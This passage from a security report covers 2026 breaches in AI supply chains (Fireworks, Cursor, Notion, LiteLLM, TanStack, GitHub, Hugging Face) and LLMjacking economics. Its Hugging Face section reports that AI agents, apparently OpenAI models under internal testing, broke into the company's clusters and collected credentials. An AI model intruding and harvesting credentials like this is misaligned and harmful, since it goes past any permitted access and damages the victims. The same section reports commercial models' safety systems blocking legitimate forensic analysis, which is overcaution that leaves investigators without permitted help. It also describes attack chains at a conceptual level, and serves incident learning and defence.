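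On 17 November, Michal Komorski, a former Uber driver from Illinois, sued Fireworks in a federal court in California on behalf of everyone affected. Uber is not a defendant. Komorski alleges that Fireworks was responsible for controlling access to the storage and failed to protect it properly. His case relies partly on an Illinois law on the use of information from driver's licences, under which he claims each violation costs at least $250. If the court accepts his argument, an AI provider could owe money to people who have never dealt with it, over data that one of its customers chose to share.

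### Coding traces and a tampered extension at Cursor

An intruder used a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks to reach Cursor's internal tools and then its users' computers, even though the key could only read one storage bucket. The bucket held traces of coding sessions, mostly from 2025, that Cursor used for training and offline analysis. Cursor reports that the bucket held traces from fewer than 0.05% of users and that fewer than 0.01% of customers had API credentials exposed.

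Those small shares are a poor guide to the damage, because the intruder needed only a few working credentials. Some credentials in the traces gave access to online tools that Cursor's staff used. This suggests that Cursor employees, who presumably use the product to develop it, had left company credentials in their sessions, although Cursor does not identify whose sessions they were.

From these tools, the intruder reached archived source code that was not in production use, some of it with business contact details. They also got customer support records and emails, product usage figures, summaries of some users' conversations with the coding agent, and credentials that users had sent to the support team. The intruder could search all of this text for more keys. Cloudflare's customers had also included credentials in their support cases.

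On 29 October, the intruder used one of the stolen credentials to tamper with an extension that Cursor, a code editor, was serving to its users. Extensions add features to the editor, and users install them from a marketplace. This one connects the editor to Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic. Cursor serves extensions from a cache of ready copies to speed up downloads, and the intruder placed tampered copies directly in that cache.

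Anthropic had not published these altered copies, and the attack did not rely on any flaw in its product. Open VSX, the public registry that supplies extensions to Cursor's marketplace, never contained them. Only someone who compared the original with the copy users received would therefore have found the change.

Cursor's *Security notice*, published the same day, gives the period of exposure as about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, or roughly eleven hours. At most 5,000 users requested the affected versions from the cache that day, so no more than that received the tampered extension. The extension collected details about the computer and tried to set up lasting remote access. That access required administrator rights, which the extension lacked on most machines, so the intruder could probably control far fewer than 5,000 computers.

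Cursor nevertheless told affected users to replace every credential accessible from their computer. This was sensible because the extension had collected the names of environment variables but not their values, and a working remote connection would have let the intruder return for the values. Removing the extension was not enough, since it left behind programs that kept running.

Cursor found that the intruder had not reached its production systems, the Cursor app or the app's official updates. It releases the app from a separate code-hosting system, and the intruder never got into that system or obtained the keys that sign releases. The separation prevented a much larger attack, but it didn't protect the extension cache. Whether the app or an extension is compromised makes little difference to a user, because an extension runs on the same computer as the app and can often read the same files.

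A read-only key had led to a system with write access, as in the invented company. To find this path, Cursor would have had to search the traces for credentials and work out what each one gave access to.

Cursor's own monitoring detected the unauthorised activity. The company then deactivated the key, replaced the exposed credentials and, as a precaution, replaced every other credential across its internal systems. It also redeployed all of its production infrastructure and temporarily shut down some services, which disrupted features for users. Cursor acknowledges that much of this went beyond what the evidence required, but a company that doesn't know how far an intruder could have gone may have little choice.

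Like Fireworks, Cursor added to its findings over time. Its first notice named one tampered version of the extension, and it later named a second. In its account of 13 November, Cursor traced the attack to Fireworks and described the stolen support data and source code. Cursor last saw activity from the intruder on 1 November and blocked that attempt.

### Chat transcripts at Notion

Notion, which makes software for documents and shared work, used Fireworks to run open-weight models that answered users' requests and to sort chat transcripts into categories. The sorting supported Insights, a feature that shows customers how they use Notion's AI. The breach exposed transcripts sent for sorting, from fewer than 1% of workspaces (the separate areas that Notion gives to each team or company).

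According to Notion (2026), Fireworks told it on the evening of 2 November that intruders had accessed a small set of data. Notion examined the data and found only synthetic test data, with no customer conversations. It disconnected its systems from Fireworks by the next morning anyway, and on 4 November it deleted all the data it had there.

On 6 November, Fireworks told Notion that the intruders might have accessed customer data after all. On 8 November, it confirmed the final set of affected data, which this time included real transcripts. Notion contacted the affected customers the next day.

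Notion had acted quickly on a report that seemed harmless. But disconnecting and deleting data can only prevent further theft, and the intruders had already accessed the data. Deletion can also hinder an investigation if it removes the only record of what was there. Fireworks gave Notion the affected dataset four days after Notion had deleted its data, so a copy must have survived, and it may have been among the evidence that investigators had preserved.

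For the vast majority of affected workspaces, the transcripts had no label showing their author or source. They also left out the results of tool calls, such as the contents of documents the AI had looked up. These omissions reduce the harm, but the text of a conversation can still identify its author. Someone who asks an AI to improve a letter may paste in the whole letter, with names and an address. Notion advised affected customers to treat the material as exposed.

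Removing names from the transcripts also made it harder for Notion to work out whose data the thief had taken and whom to warn. Notion did contact affected customers and gave them a way to view the data inside their workspaces, so it must have matched the transcripts to workspaces another way, perhaps using its own records.

### Whether one intruder was behind all three

When David published his reconstruction in mid-November, Fireworks had not explained how it lost its internal credentials. An infostealer, a leaked file or a dishonest employee could have been the cause, and no public evidence favours one over the others. Other inference providers therefore know what happened after the theft but not which weakness to look for in their own systems.

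Fireworks blames a financially motivated group that steals access to language models and resells it, a form of LLMjacking. Bot Mutiny says it could not verify this claim. Claims Journal reports that the evidence links the group to the early October break-in, but that Fireworks gave no information about who was responsible for the later one.

The best evidence for a single intruder is that all three customers trace their losses to Fireworks within a few weeks. Cursor's connection is especially close because the intruder started with a key that Fireworks had exposed. But Cursor doesn't say when the key was stolen, so it could have come from either break-in. As David notes, none of the public statements confirms that one intrusion caused all three incidents.

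The thefts also look like the work of people with more than one aim. A group that sells model access could use the API keys, and might have tampered with the extension to collect more from developers' computers. Licence images are more useful for identity fraud. The intruder may have copied whatever the credentials gave access to, or different people may have used the credentials. Google researchers quoted by Greig say some groups in this trade specialise in breaking in and then pass the access to others.

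The number of intruders affects how long Fireworks' customers are in danger. If there was only one, shutting that person out of a system may end the danger to that system. If several people have copies of the secrets, blocking one of them does little, and each secret stays dangerous until its owner cancels it. Customers can't tell how many people have copies, so it is safer to assume that several do.

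### Other services that stored customers' keys

Braintrust, the evaluation platform, lost customers' keys before Fireworks did. It discovered the intrusion on 4 May 2026. *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks* (Paganini, 2026) quotes the notice in which the company confirmed unauthorised access to one of its Amazon cloud accounts. The account held secrets that customers used to connect to AI models in the cloud.

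Braintrust needs a key to test a customer's model, and it has to store that key in a form it can recover because it must present the actual key to the model provider. A website, by contrast, only has to check whether a password is right, so it can store a scrambled version that nobody can turn back into the original. Encrypting the stored key would not stop an intruder inside a system that can decrypt it, as at Vercel.

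Braintrust emailed its customers on 5 May, the day after the intrusion was discovered. TechCrunch's *AI evaluation startup Braintrust confirms breach* quotes the email, which asked every customer to replace their stored keys, although the company had contacted only "one impacted customer" and had found no evidence of wider exposure. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that Braintrust had confirmed a security incident but had "no evidence of a breach at this time," a distinction that is hard to see given that an intruder had been in an account that held customers' secrets.

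Braintrust's advice that everyone replace their keys was better than the wording. One day into an investigation, a count of one victim is weak evidence of how many keys an intruder copied, as the later experience at Fireworks suggests. Customers who followed the advice were protected from further use of their old keys even if the investigation later found more victims.

Braintrust learned of the intrusion from a report of suspicious behaviour, according to SecurityWeek. Customers are often better placed than the platform to notice the theft of a model key, because the charges appear on their bills. The platform may see nothing once the thief uses the copied key elsewhere.

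An attacker also obtained customers' secrets from Trigger.dev, which runs scheduled and background jobs, including jobs that use AI, for software developers. *Security Disclosure*, the company's notice of 1 November (Allam, 2026), reports that the attacker gained access to environment variables for "a subset of organizations" and that Trigger.dev blocked the exploit. That wording suggests a software flaw rather than a stolen login. Like Fireworks, Trigger.dev needs the variables because a job that calls an outside service must have the key when it runs.

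Trigger.dev emailed the owners of all the affected accounts but did not say in the notice how many accounts were affected or whether the environment variables included keys to AI models. Some probably did, given what its customers build, but losing other common contents, such as database passwords, could do more damage.

Even an exact number of affected customers would be a poor measure of the harm. The one affected Braintrust customer may have lost a key that it could replace the same day. Uber was also a single customer, but the storage accessible with Fireworks' credentials held the licence details of 149,346 people.

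## Case reports of tampered software packages and datasets

Fireworks, Braintrust and Trigger.dev each held keys for many customers, so one break-in could expose many keys. An attacker can also collect keys from many companies by tampering with software those companies install. This is one form of supply-chain attack, which reaches its victim through software or a service the victim trusts. In spring 2026, attackers tampered with a popular AI gateway and then with a set of tools for building websites. In July, a malicious dataset gave an intruder similar access at Hugging Face.

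### Why one process can read many secrets

When a program starts another program, the second one normally receives a copy of the first one's environment variables. A build server starts many programs this way to fetch a project's code, test it, scan it for known flaws, and publish the finished package to a public registry. Only the publishing step needs the publishing key, but if all the steps share one environment, every program in the sequence can read that key, including programs the server has just downloaded from the internet.

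An AI gateway has a similar weakness, because malicious code running inside it can steal the keys to every connected model provider at once. LiteLLM, a free and widely used gateway, connects to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft's Azure, Amazon's Bedrock and other services, according to NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* (2026). Developers' computers are also good targets because they hold keys for source code, cloud accounts and databases, often in files with the same names and locations on every machine.

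Attackers can get malicious code onto the machines that train and run AI models through ordinary software updates. Unless a project specifies the exact version of a package, which is called pinning, it usually gets the newest version, whoever published it. Most packages also install other packages they depend on, so a company can receive a tampered one that none of its engineers chose.

### The LiteLLM packages of March 2026

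The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a program that scans software for known flaws. Attackers compromised Trivy on 19 March 2026, according to an analysis by the security company Datadog that the trade news site TechInformed cites. LiteLLM's build server used Trivy without pinning its version.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's two top executives, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), say they believe a tampered copy of Trivy then ran during a routine scan and read the build server's environment variables, which contained long-lived keys for publishing LiteLLM. One of these was for PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. The scanner did not need that key, but it had access because all the build steps shared an environment.

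On 24 March, the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. As with the tampered extension at Cursor, the malicious code was only in the copy that users received, so a developer who inspected LiteLLM's source code on GitHub would have found nothing wrong.

According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious code searched for environment variables, database passwords, Kubernetes tokens, credentials for the three largest cloud providers, and SSH keys, which give access to remote machines. It encrypted whatever it found and sent it to a web address that contained LiteLLM's name but did not belong to the company, so someone reading a network log could easily have mistaken this for normal traffic.

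PyPI blocked the two versions about 40 minutes after the first one appeared. NetSPI cites a count of 95 million LiteLLM downloads in the preceding month, which averages about 88,000 every 40 minutes, so the attackers could have reached many machines before the block. The number of malicious downloads must be lower than 88,000, since many projects had pinned an older version. The number of affected companies is lower still, because one build server may download the same package hundreds of times.

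The malicious versions did not affect people who ran LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made copy of the gateway with everything it needs, because the image pins its packages to fixed versions. Customers of LiteLLM's hosted service were also unaffected. The malicious versions therefore probably reached more developers' computers and build servers than large production gateways. Such machines hold many keys, so they would still have been valuable targets.

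LiteLLM's explanation of the cause is provisional. The company first suspected that someone had taken over a maintainer's PyPI account, and a few days later it traced the stolen keys to Trivy. It hired Mandiant to check. The evidence that earlier releases were clean is stronger. LiteLLM compared 20 of them with their source code and published a digital fingerprint of each so that anyone can check a copy. An outside company, Veria Labs, reviewed the result.

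Press reports and security companies link the attack to a group called TeamPCP, which specialises in planting malicious code in software that programmers use. According to Datadog's analysis, the same campaign moved on to packages from Telnyx, a communications company, on 27 March.

### What Mercor lost

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to help produce training data for AI laboratories. It was the first organisation to confirm it was a victim of this campaign, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026). Mercor spokesperson Heidi Hagberg told Fortune that the company was "one of thousands of companies" affected through LiteLLM and that outside investigators were examining the breach (Nolan, 2026).

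Mercor confirmed the breach but not the loss of any particular data. Hagberg declined to tell TechCrunch whether anyone had accessed or copied information about customers or contractors. The detailed claims come from Lapsus$, an extortion gang that says it has about four terabytes of Mercor's data, including 939 gigabytes of source code. But The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the gang claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes.

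Lapsus$ also published samples, including what looked like Slack messages and records from an internal ticketing system, and two videos that supposedly showed contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The samples are better evidence than the total because journalists could look at them. They suggest that the gang had some of Mercor's internal material, but they don't show how much.

The most damaging loss for the AI laboratories would be the tasks they set Mercor's experts, along with the model answers and grading instructions. A competitor could use these to work out which skills a laboratory was trying to teach its next model and how it measured success. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) presents the exposure of training methods as fact. Nolan is more careful and calls the reports about customers' datasets and secret projects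 unconfirmed, which the public evidence supports.

It is also unclear how the thieves used the tampered LiteLLM package to reach Mercor's data. The package collected credentials, and someone presumably used one of them to enter Mercor's systems, but Mercor has not said which one or what it gave access to. How Lapsus$ got the data is also unknown. Nolan cites researchers at the security company Wiz who believed that TeamPCP had recently begun working with Lapsus$ and other extortion groups. If so, the people who tampered with LiteLLM may never have entered Mercor's systems themselves.

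Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI continued its projects and investigated whether its own training data had been exposed, according to a WIRED report summarised in TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. The Next Web reports that Anthropic also investigated. Meta's and OpenAI's decisions are not a good guide to what the thieves took, because a laboratory that depends on a supplier may keep using it after a serious loss.

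Dina (2026) reports in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor had lost its business with Meta by July because of the breach, but its customers still included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Mercor was then, a few months after the breach, in early talks about an investment that would value it at $20 billion, twice its value the previous October.

The contractors may have lost more than the laboratories. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) counts at least seven class actions over information that includes biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers. The Next Web reports that one such case covers more than 40,000 people. No court has tested these claims. If thieves did get the screenshots, the laboratories could be harmed too, because a screenshot taken while a contractor worked on a confidential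 task may show the task.

### Valid certificates on malicious TanStack packages

After the breach, LiteLLM began replacing its stored publishing keys with short-lived credentials. TanStack, a collection of free JavaScript tools for building websites, already used such credentials to publish its packages when attackers took over its releases on 11 May 2026.

Under this arrangement, GitHub issues each release job a short-lived signed token when it starts. The token identifies the job, and the npm registry accepts it as permission to publish. The project doesn't keep a permanent npm key on its build server, so a malicious scanner like the one at LiteLLM wouldn't find one in the environment variables.

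GitLab's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) describes how the attackers combined three weaknesses to steal TanStack's publishing token. They proposed a change to TanStack's code, as anyone can with a public project, and the build system ran part of it. This let them plant files in a cache that the release jobs also used. When a release job loaded those files, the attackers' code took the token from the machine's memory. The token's short life gave little protection because the attackers were already on the machine when GitHub issued it.

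Within six minutes, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, two for each package. The code stole cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and SSH keys. It could also spread itself, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026).

These versions had valid provenance attestations, which are signed statements of how and where a package was built that users can check before installing it. *Postmortem* (Hsu, 2026), written for Nx, a software company the attack also reached, says that users could not tell the malicious versions from genuine ones. The attestations were valid because TanStack's own release system had published the packages under TanStack's identity. An attestation can confirm this without revealing that someone had tampered with the files the system used.

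Attestations might have worked better at LiteLLM. The attackers uploaded packages from outside the build system, so the packages could not have had a genuine attestation that the system had built them. Software that required one would have rejected them. The check is therefore much more useful against an attacker who has stolen a publishing key than against one who controls the publishing machine.

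Automated systems installed the malicious versions almost at once. At Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, the code ran on build servers at 19:21 UTC, about a minute after the attackers started publishing and before any person could have reviewed the packages.

Grafana Labs replaced the credentials it believed it had lost but missed one, according to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026). An attacker began copying code with that credential on 14 May, took all of the company's repositories (stored projects of source code and related files), and demanded a ransom to keep them private. The company refused to pay. It learned that it had missed a credential only on 16 May, after the attacker had published the demand.

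Grafana Labs said the attacker copied its code without altering it, and Mandiant, which searched the company's logs independently, agreed. The stolen repositories also held business contact details and internal notes because some teams had stored documents in them. Grafana Labs found no unauthorised access to customers' production systems.

The Hacker News (2026) lists OpenAI and the French AI developer Mistral AI among the other companies affected. This confirms that the packages reached AI developers, but it doesn't mean that thieves got models or training data. The security company Socket suspects TeamPCP of the attack, according to heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* (2026), but other groups may have used the credentials afterwards. Grafana Labs, for example, distinguishes the attackers who planted the code from those who later demanded money.

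### From one developer's token to GitHub's code

The best-documented chain of compromises from TanStack reached GitHub. It began 77 minutes after the last malicious version appeared, when a contributor to Nx's software installed one of the packages while working on an unrelated project.

That project had a setting that should have prevented this by making the package installer refuse any version less than seven days old. People often discover malicious packages within hours, which is why the rule existed. But the project also specified an old version of the installer that didn't support the setting. The installer ignored it without a warning, so the developer had no reason to think the protection was off.

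The malicious code stole the developer's GitHub token. Just over a minute later, the attackers used it to add an automated job to Nx's repositories that would collect more of the company's secrets. They named the job after a common security check and deleted records of earlier runs. After TanStack's compromise became public that night, Nx checked its own repositories and found no malicious package, but it did not realise that a contributor had installed one elsewhere.

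On 15 May, someone used the token again with different software. Hsu suggests that the thieves had sold the token or changed their tools, or that a second person was involved. Nx's logs had recorded suspicious activity since 11 May, but nobody was watching them.

At 12:30 UTC on 18 May, the attackers published a tampered version of Nx Console, an extension for Microsoft's code editor VS Code. They could do this because any core contributor could release the extension without a second person's approval. Nx required that approval for its main products but had overlooked the extension. The tampered version passed Microsoft's automated checks.

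A maintainer discovered the tampered extension by luck, through the email that Microsoft's marketplace sends publishers whenever a new version appears. The maintainer knew that nobody had planned a release and withdrew the extension 17 minutes after the upload. The tampered version stayed on Open VSX, the other registry that carried it, for about 36 minutes because Open VSX sends no such email and the maintainer did not immediately think to check there.

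It is unclear how many people installed the extension. Microsoft counted 28 installations, and Open VSX counted 41 downloads from 21 network addresses. Nx recorded about 6,000 activations, one for each time the extension started. Repeated activations by the same users seem unlikely to explain the gap alone. Hsu thinks Microsoft's number may leave out automatic updates.

One of the affected computers belonged to a GitHub employee. According to a SANS Internet Storm Center report (2026), the extension updated itself on the machine during those few minutes and stole the employee's secrets, after which the attackers moved through GitHub's internal build systems. If Microsoft's count omits automatic updates, it excludes this installation, which did the most damage.

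Wales (2026), GitHub's head of security, reports in *調査報告* that the company detected the intrusion on the same day and isolated the employee's machine. By then, the attackers had copied thousands of GitHub's internal repositories. The usual figure of about 3,800 comes from the attackers. In a statement quoted in WSO2's *Unauthorized access to GitHub’s internal repositories* (2026), GitHub called it "directionally consistent" with its own findings. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) later gave the same number without naming its source, which makes it seem more certain than it is.

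GitHub found no sign that the attackers had reached customers' repositories. That greatly limited the damage, since AI developers and many other companies keep their code there. But some of the internal repositories contained excerpts from customers' support requests. Support requests often include pasted credentials, as they did at Cloudflare and Cursor, although GitHub has not reported finding any.

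GitHub began replacing its most important secrets that day. It later replaced the key it uses to sign updates for Enterprise Server, the version of GitHub that customers run on their own machines. A customer's server uses the signature to check that an update comes from GitHub, so a thief with the key could make a malicious update look genuine. Wales describes the replacement as a precaution and does not report that anyone stole the key. Each customer has to install the new public key before the server will accept future updates.

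Each affected company has described its own step in the chain from the malicious TanStack package to the stolen GitHub code, so this chain is more certain than the one from LiteLLM to Mercor, where accounts of the middle steps are missing. The attackers needed to compromise only one developer at Nx and one employee at GitHub, neither of whom had done anything unusual.

### A malicious dataset at Hugging Face

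The intruder at Hugging Face got in through a dataset. Some datasets include a small program that loads their files, and others have configuration files that an attacker can get software to treat as instructions. A platform that processes datasets from the public may therefore run a stranger's code, though developers tend to think of a dataset as something a program only reads.

The malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses at Hugging Face to run code on a worker, a machine that processes data. Unlike data poisoning, this attack targeted the computer that opened the dataset, so it would have worked even if nobody had trained a model on the data.

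The intruder then took control of the whole machine, collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud and computing clusters, and used them to enter several internal clusters over a weekend. As at LiteLLM, a machine that handled untrusted material also held credentials for other systems. Running data loaders in isolation, without access to such credentials, would have made the first step much less useful to the intruder.

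Hugging Face has not described the internal datasets that the intruder read. When it published its account on 16 July 2026, it had discovered the intrusion only that week and was still checking whether the datasets included data from customers or partners. As at Fireworks, the full loss may be larger than first reported.

The company was more definite about tampering, saying it had found no evidence of changes to public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site). It also said that it had "verified clean" its published software packages and container images. The second statement is stronger because it reports a completed check. Finding no evidence is less conclusive when the intruder has held cluster credentials for a weekend, although people who download a popular public model might notice a change to it.

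AI agents carried out the attack, taking thousands of separate actions from many temporary machines. Hugging Face did not know at first which model was directing them. The attack later turned out to come from OpenAI models that were being tested internally.

Hugging Face also used AI to find and investigate the intrusion. A language model sorted its security alerts, and a pattern across several of them revealed the break-in. The company then had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct what had happened, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoy actions. It estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days.

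The investigators first tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models. This required submitting large numbers of real attack commands, which the providers' safety systems blocked because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need one.

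Hugging Face stands to benefit from this advice because its business depends on people using open-weight models. It also says that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models, and it reported the problem to the providers. They might solve it by giving verified investigators wider access, but a company may not have time to apply during a break-in.

Protecting credentials was a second reason to run the analysis in-house, and it would have applied even if the commercial models had processed the request. The attack log referred to credentials the intruder had collected, some of which might still have worked. Sending the log to an outside provider would have put those credentials on another company's systems, possibly in stored traces like those that Cursor and Notion lost through Fireworks.

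## Incident responders' data on frequency and on what stolen access is used for

Case reports show how a break-in can spread, but organisations that investigate many breaches or collect records of them provide better estimates of how often this happens. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* pools records from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurance brokers. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* covers only Mandiant's own investigations. The two reports give similar figures for stolen credentials but very different figures for suppliers.

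### How often intruders use stolen credentials

Verizon collected data on more than 31,000 security incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. It classed more than 22,000 of them as breaches, meaning that someone had confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party. It then examined how intruders first got in for about 20,000 of these breaches, excluding those caused by employees' mistakes or misuse of their access. Intruders first got in with a stolen credential in 13% of these cases and by exploiting a software flaw in 31%.

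A year earlier, stolen credentials had accounted for 22%, but part of the drop comes from a change in method. Verizon added a category called pretexting, in which an attacker talks a victim into helping, for instance by posing as an employee who needs a password reset. Some of these cases would previously have counted as credential abuse. Under the old method the figure would have been 16%, so about six percentage points of the nine-point drop are real.

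Counting only how breaches begin also leaves out most of what happened in the AI cases. Attackers reached LiteLLM's publishing key through a tampered scanner, and GitHub's intruders started with an extension. When Verizon counted credential abuse at any point in a breach, the share rose to 39%, higher than for any other method it compared. That figure is more useful to a company working out what its keys can reach, because it includes credentials that intruders pick up along the way.

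Mandiant reports its sample size in hours of work, more than 500,000 in 2025, which can't be compared directly with a number of breaches. Among investigations where it could identify how the intruder got in, 9% involved entry through stolen credentials, down from 16% in 2024, and 32% involved entry through an exploit. Its definition of stolen credentials covers those from infostealers, exposed source code, criminal forums and leaked databases. In these cases, the earliest sign of the intruder is typically a successful login.

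The 9% probably understates how many intruders began with someone else's credential, because Mandiant counts voice phishing separately. In voice phishing, a caller tricks an employee or a help desk, often to get a password or a reset of the second login factor. It accounted for 11% of all cases and was the most common way into cloud systems, at 23% of cloud break-ins, according to Google Cloud (2026). Most AI pipelines run in the cloud, so the cloud figure is probably the better guide for them.

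Verizon also compared ransomware victims with records of leaked credentials. It found that 73% of the victims had a leak within the year, and half of that group had one in the 95 days before the attack. This is weaker evidence of a link than it seems, because small organisations in the data had a median of seven leaks a year, or one about every 52 days. If the leaks were spread evenly, most of these organisations would have had one in any 95-day period, whether or not they were attacked.

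### Why the counts of third-party breaches differ

According to Verizon, 48% of breaches in its latest data involved a third party, up from 30% a year earlier. Mandiant puts third-party compromise at 5%. Most of the difference arises because the two companies count different things.

Verizon counts a breach if a vendor held the stolen data, if the intruder came in through a vendor's access to the victim, or if a vendor's software had a flaw or a backdoor. The last condition is very broad, since almost every company runs software written by others. It covers most of the breaches that began with an exploit, which may be more than half of the 48%. Mandiant counts only intrusions where the intruder first got in using a foothold in another organisation they had broken into.

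The table applies the two definitions to cases from earlier sections and to one ordinary exploit. Verizon itself uses Snowflake and Drift as examples, and the other answers follow from the definitions.

| Case | Third party for Verizon? | Third party for Mandiant? |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves log in to a Snowflake customer's instance with an old password | Yes | No, stolen credentials |
| Thieves use Drift's tokens to copy a customer's Salesforce records | Yes | Yes |
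| A developer installs the tampered LiteLLM package, which steals keys | Yes | No, software supply chain |
| An intruder exploits a flaw in a program the company bought | Yes | No, exploit |

A company deciding whether to give a vendor a key wants to know how often a break-in at a supplier spreads to its customers. Mandiant's definition fits that question better than Verizon's, but its 5% figure is probably too low, because one break-in at a supplier can expose hundreds of customers, as at Salesloft, and few of them will hire Mandiant. Verizon's figure may be too high, because Verizon has expanded its bulk collection of data on large extortion campaigns, and each victim of a campaign may add to the total.

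The samples differ as much as the definitions. Ransomware appears in 48% of the breaches that Verizon analysed but in only 13% of Mandiant's investigations. Verizon gathers data on ransomware gangs in bulk and acknowledges that its sample may overrepresent such a common type of breach. It also suspects that the gangs invent many of the victims they advertise. Its margin of error for breaches, 0.9 percentage points, accounts for chance but not for problems like these.

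Verizon used records from inside third parties' cloud accounts to measure how quickly these suppliers fixed known weaknesses. Only 23% of the organisations fixed every case of missing or faulty multi-factor login. For weak passwords and excessive permissions, it took almost eight months to fix half of the problems. In a separate set of records, 14% of organisations had a Snowflake administrator account without multi-factor login, compared with 37% on rented cloud infrastructure in general. Verizon thinks the 2024 thefts persuaded most Snowflake customers to act.

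Neither set of figures shows how many breaches reached an AI pipeline. Verizon lists web and mail servers among the most frequent targets, but those labels describe a machine's function and don't show whether it gave access to training data or model weights. The most common type of stolen data, found in 67% of breaches, is "internal," which mostly means emails, plans and reports but could easily include a stolen set of prompts.

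### How thieves sell access to language models

LLMjacking lets thieves make money from a credential without copying any data. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), written with Mandiant, is the fullest account so far by investigators who worked for the victims. The victims were in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region, and included banks, retailers, technology companies and transport companies, according to Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026). They used several different cloud and model providers, so weak security at one provider does not explain the problem.

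The trade is at least two years old. *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024), by the cloud security company Sysdig, describes how it changed in the months after the company first reported it. Early thieves used models already switched on in the victim's account, while later ones tried to switch models on with stolen cloud credentials. A company that has never used a language model can therefore be billed for one if its cloud provider offers them.

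TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that thieves first get access by stealing API keys for AI services and general cloud credentials, and Sugue adds hijacked login sessions. Others don't need stolen credentials. Sysdig found sellers using search engines for internet-connected machines to look for AI servers that had no login or that a developer had left exposed.

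Attackers then test the stolen keys, because many no longer work, and those that do may have low limits or give access only to weak models. Sysdig describes sellers checking what each victim's system can run before they offer it to anyone. This testing may be the owner's best chance to catch the theft before it becomes expensive, since a few odd requests from an unfamiliar address cost almost nothing but may come shortly before many more.

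Sellers can then pool the working keys behind a proxy, a server that works much like an AI gateway but uses the stolen keys to forward customers' requests. If the proxy has enough keys, a victim who cancels one is protected but barely affects the service, which continues at other companies' expense.

Customers buy this access much as they would an ordinary subscription. Sysdig traced sales to an underground marketplace that operated through Telegram and Discord and took payment by PayPal and cryptocurrency. The buyers Sysdig identified in 2024 included people banned by AI companies and organisations in sanctioned countries. Other buyers may only want a discount and not know that the access is stolen.

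Different people can do each of these jobs. Google's researchers have said that some groups in this trade only break in and pass the access on, and Fireworks attributes its October break-in to a group that resells model access. Criminals already divide other work this way. Access brokers, for example, sell entry to companies' networks, and Verizon found that they typically ask about $700 for an ordinary account and $1,300 for an administrator's. In the summary *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026), the head of Mandiant's consulting business, reports that the median time between a break-in and the arrival of a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. At that speed, the second group's tools are probably in place before the handover.

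### What LLMjacking costs

In some cases, Google and Mandiant found fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. One victim received a bill of nearly $1 million for more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours. The thieves were selling "unlimited" AI for $60, according to a Russian news report on the findings, *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* (Antipov, 2026).

That bill works out to about 17 calls a second at $2 each. No one could type that fast, so the calls must have come from many customers at once or from automated programs. Two dollars is a lot for one chat message, but it would make more sense if the customers were giving the model long documents or running AI agents, which send a lot of text with every step.

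A subscription can sell for $60 only because someone else pays for the computing. The victim's account ran up nearly $1 million in charges in less than a working day, enough to buy more than 16,000 of these subscriptions. A company that checks its AI spending once a month would have found out far too late, but a spending cap might have stopped the calls much earlier.

These are the worst cases, so they don't show what a typical victim pays. Growth in losses is also hard to measure, because the figures aren't comparable. Sysdig's 2024 figure, already more than $100,000 a day, was an estimate of what a thief could spend, while Google's figures are charges on real accounts. Model prices and usage limits have also changed since 2024.

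Stolen access may lead to losses beyond the bill. Sysdig warns that an intruder who gets into a server connecting AI systems to a company's files and databases may be able to reach that data. It adds that buyers of stolen access may have other plans for the victim. A company that finds strange charges should therefore work out everything the key could reach, even if the provider agrees to cancel the bill.

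### Theft of models, prompts and research

Google also has evidence that intruders take proprietary models, prompts and research. This suggests a different motive from LLMjacking, in which a reseller needs only a working key. Someone who copies a company's research presumably wants to use it or knows someone who does, such as a competitor or a government.

Mandiant's figures on motive are consistent with this, although they cover all kinds of companies. Mandiant found evidence of data theft in 40% of its 2025 investigations, but extortion over stolen data in only 10%. In 70% of investigations, it saw no attempt to make money. Some of those intruders were spies, and others may have planned to sell what they took or been caught before they could make money. The median intruder went unnoticed for 122 days in espionage cases, compared with 14 days across all cases. A spy trying to steal a model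 could therefore have months to explore the network, much longer than a thief who resells computing and may be noticed within hours.

The same thief can have both motives. Mandiant found that in many of the data thefts, intruders were after credentials and information that would help them get further into the network. It investigated several cases in which intruders copied source code and then searched it for keys, including thefts by UNC6395, the group behind the Drift campaign. Stolen research code may be valuable in itself and also contain keys to other systems, so inferring a motive from the type of file is risky.

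Attackers can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in. In what Google calls a distillation attack, someone sends a model a large number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Kutscher describes this as a threat to companies' intellectual property. The attacker gets an imitation rather than the weights, and a stolen API key might let them charge the questions to somebody else. In the victim's records, this use of a stolen key could look very much like LLMjacking.

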